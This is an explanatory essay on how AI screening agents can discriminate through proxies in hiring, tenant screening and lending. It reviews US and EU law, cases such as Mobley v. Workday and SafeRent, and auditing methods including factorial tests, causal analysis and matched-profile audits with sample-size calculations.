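In Connecticut, an employer can no longer defend itself by blaming the software. The governor signed the law, Public Act 26-15, in May 2026, according to *Connecticut’s New AI Law Mandates Disclosure of Automated Employment-Related Decision Technology* (Evans, Ghavi et al., 2026). *Connecticut Just Barred the “Algorithm Did It” Defense* (lawsnap) reports that the ban on this defence began on 1 October 2026 and that duties to tell applicants and employees about the technology begin a year later. BABL AI, which sells audits of such systems, notes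 that courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, much as in California. Such evidence can also hurt an employer that found a disparity and did nothing about it.

In May 2026, Colorado legislators repealed and replaced the state's 2024 AI Act, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. They had already postponed the Act to June 2026, so it never took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights, and starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

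The replacement law clearly covers screening agents. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* applies to rankings and scores, among other outputs, if they materially influence a decision about employment, housing or lending. If an agent confused a tenant with an evicted person of the same name, the tenant could correct the mistake and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. But many industries are exempt, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, as the privacy group EPIC complains. A Colorado applicant who suspects proxy discrimination would still have to rely on ordinary discrimination law.

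### New York City's bias audits

New York City has regulated hiring software the longest, with poor results. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool on them. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

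The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. The required audit also does not cover age or disability, so it would not catch a penalty for an early graduation year and might miss one for employment gaps caused by illness.

Employers can also conclude that the law does not apply to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human conclusions. A company could argue that its agent's ranking is only one of many things its recruiters consider. The freight company would have trouble making that argument, because its recruiter starts at the top of the ranking and stops before reaching the end.

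*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The missing audits don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because an outsider cannot tell who uses a covered tool.

The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit gives stronger evidence that enforcement has failed. From July 2023 to June 2025, the city's consumer and worker protection department received only two complaints about these tools. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's helpline about the tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

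Applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know an employer used, so enforcement that relies on complaints was always likely to miss most violations. Annual audits are also poorly suited to agents. If the vendor changes the underlying model or the agent stores each recruiter's past choices, the agent in use after ten months may differ a good deal from the one audited.

### The European Union

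The EU's AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it filters job applications, evaluates candidates or assesses creditworthiness. Its duties for such systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The Act does not list private tenant screening as high-risk, but its ban on social scoring, which has applied since February 2025, might still cover a landlord's AI agent that marked people down for unrelated behaviour on social media.

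Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. The provider must manage risks, check its data for possible biases, and design the system to keep logs and allow effective human oversight. The "deployer", which uses the system, must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform the people it affects. A lender must also assess a credit-scoring system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

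A company can become a provider without meaning to. If the freight company instructs a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants, it changes the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one, and the Act then treats the company as the provider. The exemption for systems that perform only minor tasks would not apply, because a system in one of the listed areas is always high-risk if it profiles people.

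Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. In the consent and contract cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

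Adding a recruiter at the end does not necessarily avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the agent's ranking is probably the decision for the applicant in 600th place, because nobody at the freight company opens her file. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an explanation, in terms they can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company could hardly explain an agent's ranking this way without keeping the agent's traces.

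EU law also treats some proxies as sensitive data. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait, such as a spouse's name that reveals sexual orientation, gets the same protection as an explicit statement. If an agent infers applicants' ethnicity from their surnames and festival photographs, the company probably needs a special legal ground to process that inference, even if the inference doesn't affect the ranking. An American employer is normally liable only if the inference affects its decision.

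### When the vendor is liable: Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

Title VII applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. "Agent" here has its legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf, not software that uses tools. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of employers. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than only applying criteria that employers had set. Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and remove everyone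 over 40. In that case, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent.

The theory is weakest on control. Traditionally, someone is an agent only if the person they act for has a right to control them, but an employer cannot see a vendor's scoring rules, let alone supervise them. Chang replies that an employer keeps enough control if it can reconfigure features, audit the output, override decisions or end the contract. That is plausible, but nearly every software customer can do some of these things, so this test does little to distinguish vendors that are agents from those that aren't.

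Chang separates them by how much weight the vendor's output carries in the decision. If recruiters almost never override a recommendation, the vendor is an agent even though they are free to do so. Applied to the dispatcher job, this would give roughly the following results:

| Arrangement | Freight company | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The company runs its own agent on an open-weight model | Liable | Model's publisher probably not liable |
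| A vendor's agent ranks applicants and the recruiter reads from the top | Liable | Vendor probably liable too |
| A vendor sells a searchable database without scores | Liable for how it searches | Vendor probably not liable |

Liability is harder to assign when the freight company rents a general model over the internet. The company writes the instructions and chooses the tools, which suggests that it alone is liable. But if its instructions are little more than "find the best dispatchers", the model supplies most of the criteria, which is an argument for holding the model's developer liable too. The developer could argue that it never agreed to screen anyone's applicants, and I know of no decision that tests that defense.

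Chang finds further support in the agreement between three "independent drafters": Judge Lin, the Mobley plaintiffs and California's Civil Rights Council, whose 2025 rules define an agent to include those who perform "a function traditionally exercised by the employer". But the three are not very independent, since California finalised its definition after Lin's ruling, and the plaintiffs wrote their latest complaint to fit it. The federal theory still rests mainly on one trial court's decisions.

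In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a nationwide collective action, which people have to opt into. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Two months later she added to the action features from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024, over Workday's objection that they were a separate product on separate technology.

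Workday also argues that federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Judge Lin has rejected this argument, but federal appeals courts accepted it in Atlanta in 2016 and in Chicago in 2019. An applicant who thinks an agent penalised her for her graduation year may therefore have a federal disparate-impact claim in California but not in Illinois, where she would have to use state law or prove intent.

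On 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss a claim that Workday's software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. She also held that California law can cover applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

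Workday called the claims false and said its technology looks only at job qualifications, "not protected traits like race, age, or disability". That does not answer a claim about proxies. But the judge has decided only that the claim may proceed, so the plaintiffs still have to prove that the software penalises gaps.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that:

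- two different companies built the three disputed features, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them;
- employers' own recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine agency job by job;
- for most people in the collective, there is no evidence that the features ever scored them;
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation;
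- applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it sounds because most applications fail whether or not software screens them. If a feature cut older applicants' chances of an interview from 6% to 3%, nearly all of them would still report rejection or silence from both sets of employers. The comparison would need success rates by age, which apparently can't be calculated from the data.

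The missing ages and the doubt about who received a score are much more serious problems for the plaintiffs. Both concern facts that applicants cannot easily discover. The differences between customers' configurations could also defeat a nationwide class without showing that the software is fair. Applicants would then have to sue individually, which few could afford. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

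Employers will still be liable even if Workday loses. Vendors and employers usually divide the cost through an indemnity clause, in which one promises to cover the other's losses. Chang relies on such clauses to answer the objection that agency liability would cripple the software industry. Colorado's new law weakens that answer somewhat, because it voids clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts involving automated decisions, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Employers and vendors with Colorado applicants need to check their contracts before January.

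### Consumer-report law: Kistler v. Eightfold

Applicants who cannot show a disparity may still have a claim about how a vendor gathered its information. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California court in January 2026, applicants are suing Eightfold, whose software scores candidates for employers. Their claims rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California statute rather than on discrimination law.

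The federal act covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about people and sell reports to others for decisions about jobs, credit or housing. These companies must follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, and let people see and dispute the contents. An employer must get an applicant's written permission before obtaining a report, and provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold compiled and scored information about them without any of these protections. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or employers provide.

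This approach avoids most of the difficulties in Mobley's case, because the plaintiffs don't have to prove anyone's race or age, compare selection rates or establish that Eightfold was the employers' agent. Chang suggests that the lawyers chose this approach because Eightfold only makes recommendations for recruiters to review, which makes the agency theory harder to use.

If the plaintiffs win, applicants could find out what a vendor's agent collected about them and correct records that wrongly attribute someone else's eviction or conviction to them. Their ranking would not necessarily be fairer, because a vendor could disclose that it deducts points for each change of address, confirm that every address is correct, and still deduct the points.

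The act is also less likely to cover an agent that the freight company runs for itself, because the company would not be selling reports to anyone. It might cover the data broker that supplied applicant 412's addresses. If it does, the company has duties towards her as the user of the broker's report.

### Settlements over tenant and loan scores

*Louis v. SafeRent* applied similar reasoning to a vendor in housing. SafeRent sells landlords a score meant to predict how a tenant will behave. A landlord turned down Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, because of her score, and she and others sued. The plaintiffs alleged that the score relied on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and did not account for vouchers, which pay much of a tenant's rent. Credit history was the alleged proxy, because Black and Hispanic applicants have lower credit scores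 on average.

The complaint rests on the voucher as well as on different averages. Credit history may well help predict whether tenants who owe the whole rent will pay it, but it should be less useful for tenants whose rent comes largely from a public agency. A property manager's agent would make the same mistake if it read the credit report and overlooked the voucher.

SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 the court refused to dismiss the housing discrimination claim against it. The company settled for about $2.3 million in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed that for five years it would provide scores for applicants with housing vouchers only if an independent body had validated the scores. No court decided whether the score discriminated, but a careful landlord would still want a score validated before using it.

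In the credit case, Massachusetts accused the student-loan company Earnest of putting Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college in its underwriting model. The invented lender's agent found the same proxy on its own. The state also objected to a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and said that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest settled in July 2025 for $2.5 million and agreed to test its models and strengthen its internal controls.

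Earnest's model had fixed inputs, so an investigator could find the default rate in the list of inputs. An agent might look up that rate for only one applicant in fifty and mention only "repayment risk" in its summary. The federal part of the Massachusetts case would also be harder to bring now that the CFPB's rule is in effect. But the state also relied on its own consumer-protection law, which the rule does not change.

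## Choosing what the agent may look up and score

Most of the proxies in applicant 412's file got there because nobody had decided what the agent was allowed to use. A company can decide this before launch by defining the outcome the score should predict, deriving criteria from the job, lease or loan, and listing the permitted sources. It can then limit the search tool to those sources, extract the same fields for everyone, and redact cues that still identify a group. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could impose a similar rule by letting firms discriminate only on approved grounds.

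### Defining the outcome and the criteria

The instruction "Find the best dispatchers" doesn't define an outcome, so the model has to supply one. Asking who is likely to be hired is worse, because the model may then imitate employers' past hiring choices.

Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, showed how much bias a model can pick up by imitating past decisions. He took about 2 million US mortgage applications and changed approvals to denials for randomly chosen Hispanic applicants, which doubled the denial rate for Hispanic applicants from 9.5% to about 19%. He then trained a model on these decisions without giving it anyone's ethnicity. It still denied 17.3% of Hispanic applicants, compared with 6.4% of everyone else.

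Actual performance is a better target, but measuring it takes months and covers only the people whom the company hired. It is also misleading if one group gets the worst shifts. For the three running examples, a company's decisions might look like this:

| | Dispatcher job | Two-bedroom flat | Personal loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Calls handled correctly on comparable shifts | Tenant's share of the rent paid on time | Loan repaid on schedule |
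| Criteria | Route planning, phone work, availability at night | Income against that share, past rent payments | Income after regular bills, own repayment record |
| Agent may check | Past employment, journey time | Previous landlord's payment record | Credit file, current employer |
| Agent may not check | Social media, data brokers | Neighbourhood crime and income | Default rates at the applicant's college |

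Someone who knows the work has to write the criteria, which takes time. Copying them from an old job advert is quicker but brings in padding such as "passion". Vague criteria also leave the agent to interpret them. If a criterion is just "reliable", with no definition, the agent may treat rarely moving house as a sign of reliability.

### Restricting the search tool

The restriction belongs in the tool's code. If it is only in the prompt, the agent may still open a social-media profile by mistake, or because a permitted page links to it.

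The company can give the agent a few narrow functions instead of a general search box. One might check a past job and return "confirmed", "contradicted" or "not found". Another might return the journey time to the depot in minutes. A separate program can hold the names and addresses these checks need, so the agent never sees them. The company also has to block internet access wherever the agent runs its own code, or the agent could write a program that fetches the forbidden pages.

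Restricting the agent's sources means the company loses some useful information. A person with a thin résumé and an excellent public portfolio loses an advantage, though the company could ask every applicant for a work sample instead. Permitted sources can also contain proxies, since a professional profile often includes a photograph and a graduation year. Blocking a search also doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so the model may still associate a suburb with crime without looking anything up. The case for restricting sources seems to rest more on reasoning about tools than on experiments with live agents.

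### Extracting the same fields

The agent should then fill in the same short form for everyone, with fields such as months of phone work, result on the route-planning exercise and available shifts. The score should depend only on this form. With the same fields for all 1,000 applicants, the company can check whether a feature predicts equally well within each group. It couldn't do this when the agent had looked up only 60 people's addresses.

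The form should contain only facts, not assessments, because Nghiem and colleagues found that names changed the assessments in summaries more than they changed the facts. A fixed form will miss some unusual strengths. It can also penalise people whose information is missing, unless "not found" leads to a question to the applicant instead of a low score.

### Redacting identity cues

Redaction has to happen before the first model reads the file. Names, photographs, pronouns, birth dates and graduation years are easy to remove, but other cues often remain.

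The French profiles used in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* had job titles with masculine and feminine forms, so deleting the name "Marie" would have left a headline that still identified the candidate as a woman. Even with gender-neutral titles, many weak features can together identify a group.

Awards and memberships can influence a model's choices more than names do. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Castleman, Shen and colleagues gave models pairs of equally qualified candidates and allowed them to choose neither. The models were generally more likely to pick one when an award or organisation stated the candidates' race or gender than when only their names suggested it. With these explicit cues, the models wrongly preferred white men 14% of the time and candidates from the other groups 24% of the time on average. An employer that removes only the names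 may therefore leave the stronger cue in place, and the resulting errors may not favour the group it expects.

Deleting an award removes evidence of an achievement, so it can instead be listed as "award from a professional association", which keeps most of the relevant information without naming the group. Languages are harder to handle because they can reveal ethnicity but may be essential to the job. If half the drivers speak Polish, the form can record whether an applicant speaks Polish and leave out other languages.

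### Testing for association and influence

Some features, such as postcodes, may contain both useful information and clues to race. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, proposed looking inside the model for a component that is both strongly associated with a protected attribute and able to change the decision. They measure association as

association = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

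where X is the component's output, Z is the protected attribute and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each perfectly predicts the other. The high schools in the dispatcher example score only 0.13, so even a useful clue to someone's group can look small on this scale.

To measure influence, the auditor replaces a person's value for the component with a randomly chosen person's value and records how often the decision changes. If it changes in 8% of cases, the influence is 0.08. The auditor flags components that exceed chosen thresholds on both measures, and a human reviewer then judges whether each use is justified.

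Examining each part of a decision rule can reveal a disguised proxy. Suppose a bank offers loans to people in mostly white postcodes, and to people elsewhere who have shown little interest and would probably decline. Its approval rates may look balanced, but part of its rule still uses postcodes to select by race. A bank that lends in one mostly white postcode and one mostly Black one, however, may be using postcodes without selecting by race.

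Datta and colleagues tried this on a standard dataset of about 48,000 people, treating a prediction of high income as a loan approval. They removed gender and trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question was about relationship status, which mostly reveals gender because its values include "husband" and "wife". Their automatic repair kept that question but replaced a later one about education with a constant. This brought the influence of relationship status below the threshold. A repaired model can therefore pass the test while still using the proxy a little.

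The test requires access to the model's internal calculations, and neural networks are too large for this version. It can also miss many separate features that are weak individually but strong together. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson) extended the approach to formulas that add up weighted inputs. The test is therefore better suited to scoring code written by a screening agent than to the language model itself.

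### Tracing causal paths

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) starts from a diagram of what causes what. Arrows might run from ethnicity to an applicant's name, from the name to past job offers, and from those offers to experience and the agent's score. Someone then has to label which features are proxies and which are "resolving" variables. A proxy is a feature that ethnicity affects and that should not influence the score. A resolving variable is one that ethnicity or gender affects in a way people accept as fair.

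Choice of department is an example of a resolving variable in admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and their rate was slightly higher than men's after adjustment for department. People who accept the choice of department as fair can conclude that the overall gap is not discrimination, but those who think women were steered towards those departments may disagree.

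A score is free of proxy discrimination in this sense if setting the proxy to a different value would not change the distribution of scores:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

Here R is the score, P is the proxy, and "do" means we set the proxy ourselves and let everything it causes change too. Changing only the name on a finished résumé is a narrower test, because it leaves the work history unchanged.

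Suppose applicants with names typical of group B have one year less experience on average because past employers rejected them for their names. If each year of experience adds three points to the score, these applicants will still average three points less after the names are deleted. Leaving out a proxy is enough only if the proxy has no effect on the remaining features. In the linear version of the method, the company could close the gap by adding three points for such names. In the United States, though, openly rewarding a name typical of one ethnic group would probably be disparate treatment.

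Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that data on attributes, features and outcomes cannot generally settle whether a model discriminates in a way that no resolving variable explains. Two causal diagrams can produce the same data even though the model discriminates in only one of them. The answer therefore depends on the diagram, as the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) also points out. A convincing diagram would be hard to draw for a screening agent, because its search results change from one applicant to the next. I think the method is most useful for making people state which differences they consider fair, and why.

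### Averaging race out of a postcode

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) describes a method intended to remove proxy effects while keeping some of a disputed feature's predictive power. The method includes the protected attribute when estimating each feature's weight, then averages over its values when predicting.

In another invented set of 1,000 past dispatchers, A and B are racial groups. The west of the city has 640 dispatchers from A and 160 from B, and the east has 60 from A and 140 from B. The company first predicts their performance ratings without using race, and its model adds 5 points for a western postcode. When the company includes race, a western postcode adds only 2 points, and belonging to A adds 6.

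The other 3 points came from race. Group A makes up 80% of western dispatchers and 30% of eastern ones, and that difference of 50 percentage points, multiplied by 6, gives 3.

The company scores a new applicant without entering the person's race. It calculates one prediction as if the applicant belonged to group A and another as if they belonged to group B, then averages the two, weighting them by the groups' overall shares, 70% and 30%.

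| | Prediction if A | Prediction if B | Model that ignores race | Race averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 68 | 62 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| East | 66 | 60 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Difference | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Two applicants from the same postcode always get the same score, whatever their race. The gap between the groups' average scores falls from 1.9 points to 0.8 but doesn't disappear, because more of group A lives in the west.

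The remaining 2 points show that postcode helps predict ratings within each racial group. That justifies investigating the postcode further, but not using it yet. The 2 points could be due to chance, another protected attribute such as religion, or differences within groups that the labels A and B are too broad to capture. If they reflect the journey to work, the company should use journey time instead and check whether the postcode still improves the predictions.

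The ratings may also be biased. If supervisors unfairly marked everyone in B down by the same amount, the weight on race would absorb the bias and averaging would remove it. But if they marked down everyone from the east because many people from B live there, the bias would remain in the 2 points.

Tenev tested both kinds of bias. When he had denied random Hispanic applicants, averaging out ethnicity reduced their predicted denial rate from 17.3% to 13.5%. When he instead denied applications from the most Hispanic neighbourhoods, he averaged out both county and ethnicity. The resulting model approved most of the people he had wrongly denied, but it could no longer use differences between counties in its predictions.

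The method can also serve a small group badly, because the average mostly reflects how features work for the majority, even if they work differently for the minority. In the original mortgage data, lenders denied 80% of non-Hispanic applicants with very high debts relative to income but 75% of comparable Hispanic applicants, perhaps because the Hispanic applicants had steadier jobs.

It is also unclear which features need this treatment. Pope and Sydnor sort inputs into socially acceptable, unacceptable and contentious ones. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) prefer to treat every input that correlates with race as a potential proxy, because even one that sounds acceptable may correlate strongly with race. They used data on defendants awaiting trial in New York City to test two algorithms designed to remove proxy effects. Both would have detained substantially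 fewer Black defendants than commonly used algorithms. The broader rule is safer for an employer, but it means testing nearly every field on the form.

### Measuring what a language model weighs

A general language model has no list of feature weights to read or re-estimate, and its explanations are a poor substitute. Castleman and colleagues found models citing "better formatting" to justify a choice between equal candidates whose formatting was similar. A factorial design works better. The tester builds profiles with every combination of the chosen features, has the model score them all, and calculates how much each feature changes the score.

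*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* did this for French software developers. It combined 10,800 profiles with 16 project descriptions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each of the 172,800 pairs three times on a 10-point scale. A simple weighted sum of the features explained 90% of the variation in scores. Compared with a strong reference candidate, the main effects were:

| Change to the profile | Effect on the score |
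|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different skills | −0.7 |
| Wants remote work when the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female or Arabic name | Close to zero |

This design is good at finding effects like the penalty for charging less than the client offered. In its explanations, the model sometimes treated a low rate as a sign of inexperience, although the profile stated experience separately. A low rate could just as well mean that someone needs work quickly.

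Average effects can hide differences between groups. For profiles with an Arabic name, having no reputation on the platform lowered the score by a further 0.07 points, while a lack of experience lowered it by 0.07 points less. These differences are small, but names and other demographic features mattered more when the model ranked three profiles together. In a separate test on writers of web content, women scored significantly lower on average. A company should therefore test with the same job and the same form of comparison that its agent will use.

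For the dispatcher job, the company could vary experience (three levels), the route exercise (two), journey time (three), employment gaps (two), changes of address (two) and suburb (two). That makes 144 profiles, or 432 scores with three runs each. The tools should return prepared results, so that a new search doesn't change several things at once. Changes of address should not affect the score, because they are not among the criteria. If a western suburb adds 5 points at equal journey times, but the company's records support at most 2, the agent is adding at least 3 points without evidence.

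This design can test only the features that someone thought to vary. It also creates unusual combinations, such as a junior developer with a very high rate, so the weights may differ somewhat for real applicants.

### Checking that scores follow qualifications

An agent could ignore every identity cue and still be bad at choosing dispatchers. Castleman and colleagues tested this with pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly better qualified. They sorted the qualifications in 186 job adverts into required and preferred, and had language models write a résumé that met exactly the requirements. They then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. Nine models had to pick the better candidate or decline to choose.

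| Model | Correct with one qualification different | Correct with three different |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

The ranges cover résumés written by two different models. Most errors were refusals to choose, which do little harm if a person then reads both résumés. But an agent that has to rank 1,000 people can't refuse to choose. On real résumés from Reddit, edited in the same way, accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points.

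When Castleman and colleagues forced the models to choose between equally qualified candidates, several favoured women and Black candidates, while GPT-5 showed almost no difference. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Accuracy generally rose with model size, so newer models probably identify the better candidate more often, but the imbalance between groups did not reliably shrink as size increased.

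Castleman and colleagues call accuracy on the unequal pairs "criterion validity", which is easy to confuse with the criterion-related validity in the US selection guidelines. Their test shows only whether a model follows the advert, and an agent could follow a bad advert perfectly. The freight company would need both kinds of evidence, but it can run the résumé test before it has hired anyone.

### Do these tests require data on race?

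The association test and the averaging method both require data on real people's protected attributes. *Race-Aware Algorithms* describes the legal concern that builders who take race into account to prevent bias against Black people may be discriminating against white people. Some scholars assume that this is discrimination. Collecting the data also puts privacy at risk, because the company can leak it or let the agent see it.

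The best reply is that a company without this data cannot tell the 5 from the 2. It would keep using the postcode at its full weight and unknowingly mark people down for their race. Yang and Dobbie found that all the commonly used inputs in their setting were strongly correlated with race, so dropping every correlated feature is unrealistic. Datta and colleagues argue that an auditor who infers someone's race to find discrimination is using it for a different and justified purpose. Prince and Schwarcz go further and suggest requiring firms to collect and disclose data on protected groups.

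Using race to estimate weights also differs from giving applicants points for their race, since people with identical files still get identical scores. But the Office of Legal Counsel's objection to changes made for racial balance could still apply, and Tenev expressly takes no position on whether his methods are lawful. As with the address deduction, it would help to record a neutral reason for the change, which here is that the old weight partly measured race instead of performance.

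The objection is much weaker against the factorial design and the paired résumés. Both use invented people, so a company can run them without knowing any real applicant's race, and a lack of data doesn't justify skipping them. For the other tests, the company can ask applicants to volunteer the information on a separate form that neither the agent nor the recruiter can open.

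## Testing the agent with matched profiles

An agent that follows qualifications closely can still score the same person differently under another name. A matched-profile audit checks for this by submitting profiles that differ only in an identity cue, such as the name, and comparing the decisions. Like the factorial design, it uses invented applicants, so the company can run it before accepting applications. The audit tests the agent as a whole, so finding which step responded to the name requires replaying steps separately.

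### From newspaper adverts to language models

The method comes from field experiments on employers. In early experiments, researchers sent pairs of actors, one Black and one white, to interview for the same jobs. But no two actors are exactly alike, and the actors knew what the experiment was about. Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided both problems in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) by sending paper résumés.

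For "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?", Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan chose first names that were much more common among white babies than Black babies born in Massachusetts in the 1970s, or the reverse. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not recognise them as Black names, although they were distinctively Black in the birth records. They answered more than 1,300 job adverts in Boston and Chicago, usually sending four résumés to each, and assigned the names to the résumés at random.

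Résumés with white names led to a callback 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for Black names. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black ones. An audit that used only weak résumés would therefore have found a smaller gap.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. They sampled up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company and sent most jobs four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25% to 23%. Men and women did equally well on average, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies, because some favoured men and others favoured women. An average near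 zero can hide gaps in opposite directions, so a company that uses one agent for many jobs should look at the results for each job.

### Setting up the test

The freight company starts by writing profiles of invented dispatchers, with no name, pronoun or age and no school that hints at a person's group. Most of the profiles should be borderline, because a name can hardly change the decision on someone the agent would always accept or always reject. In AgentFairBench, a test of hiring, lending and medical decisions, Morla and colleagues found that Claude Haiku advanced 99% of the strong job candidates, 51% of the borderline ones and almost none of the weak ones. The company should also include a few strong and weak profiles, since the gap may vary with quality, as it did in Boston and Chicago. Someone who knows the job should read the profiles too. The hiring expert who reviewed those in AgentFairBench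 could not classify three of them without knowing how senior the job was.

Names are the usual cue because they fit on any résumé. The company should use many names for each group. Kline and colleagues used about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex, and they found that employers' responses did not differ significantly between first names within a combination. This suggests that employers were responding to race and sex rather than to a few odd names. Names can't signal disability and are a poor guide to age, so those need other cues, such as a statement on the form or a graduation year.

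The test profiles should enter the system where real applications do. If the company removes names before the agent reads a file, the audit then also tests whether the removal works.

The company should randomise which names go with which profiles, the order of submission and, where the agent compares people, each person's place in the list. It should never put two versions of the same person in one pool, because near-duplicates are rare among real applicants and could reveal the test. It can add one version to a fixed pool of invented applicants, record its score and whether it reaches the top tenth, clear the agent's memory and repeat with the other version. As in the factorial design, the tools should return stored results instead of running new searches.

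Each version then needs at least two identical runs, and preferably three, because language models often give different answers to the same question. Haiku, for example, gave exactly the same score on only 35% of repeated calls. Setting a model's temperature (its randomness setting) to zero reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it; Llama 3.1 8B repeated its score 97% of the time at that setting.

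### How many pairs it takes

With a yes-or-no decision, most pairs get the same decision under both names and add nothing to the gap. Let b be the share of pairs in which only the version with a group A name passes, and c the share in which only the version with a group B name does. The gap is g = b − c, and the share of pairs with different decisions is d = b + c. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would produce.

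Each pair adds +1, −1 or 0 to the count, so the estimated gap has a variance of (d − g²)/n, where n is the number of pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% significance level, the gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 2.8² × (d − g²) / g²

Suppose the company wants to detect a 2-point gap and expects 10% of pairs to get different decisions, 6% in favour of A and 4% in favour of B. It needs 7.84 × 0.0996 / 0.0004, or about 1,950 pairs. That means 3,900 runs of the agent before any repeats.

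| Pairs with different decisions | To detect a 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 pairs | 970 | 150 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 1,950 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 620 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. The audit also needs to be larger if the agent's decisions vary randomly between runs, because this variation raises d without changing g. Averaging several runs of each version reduces this noise.

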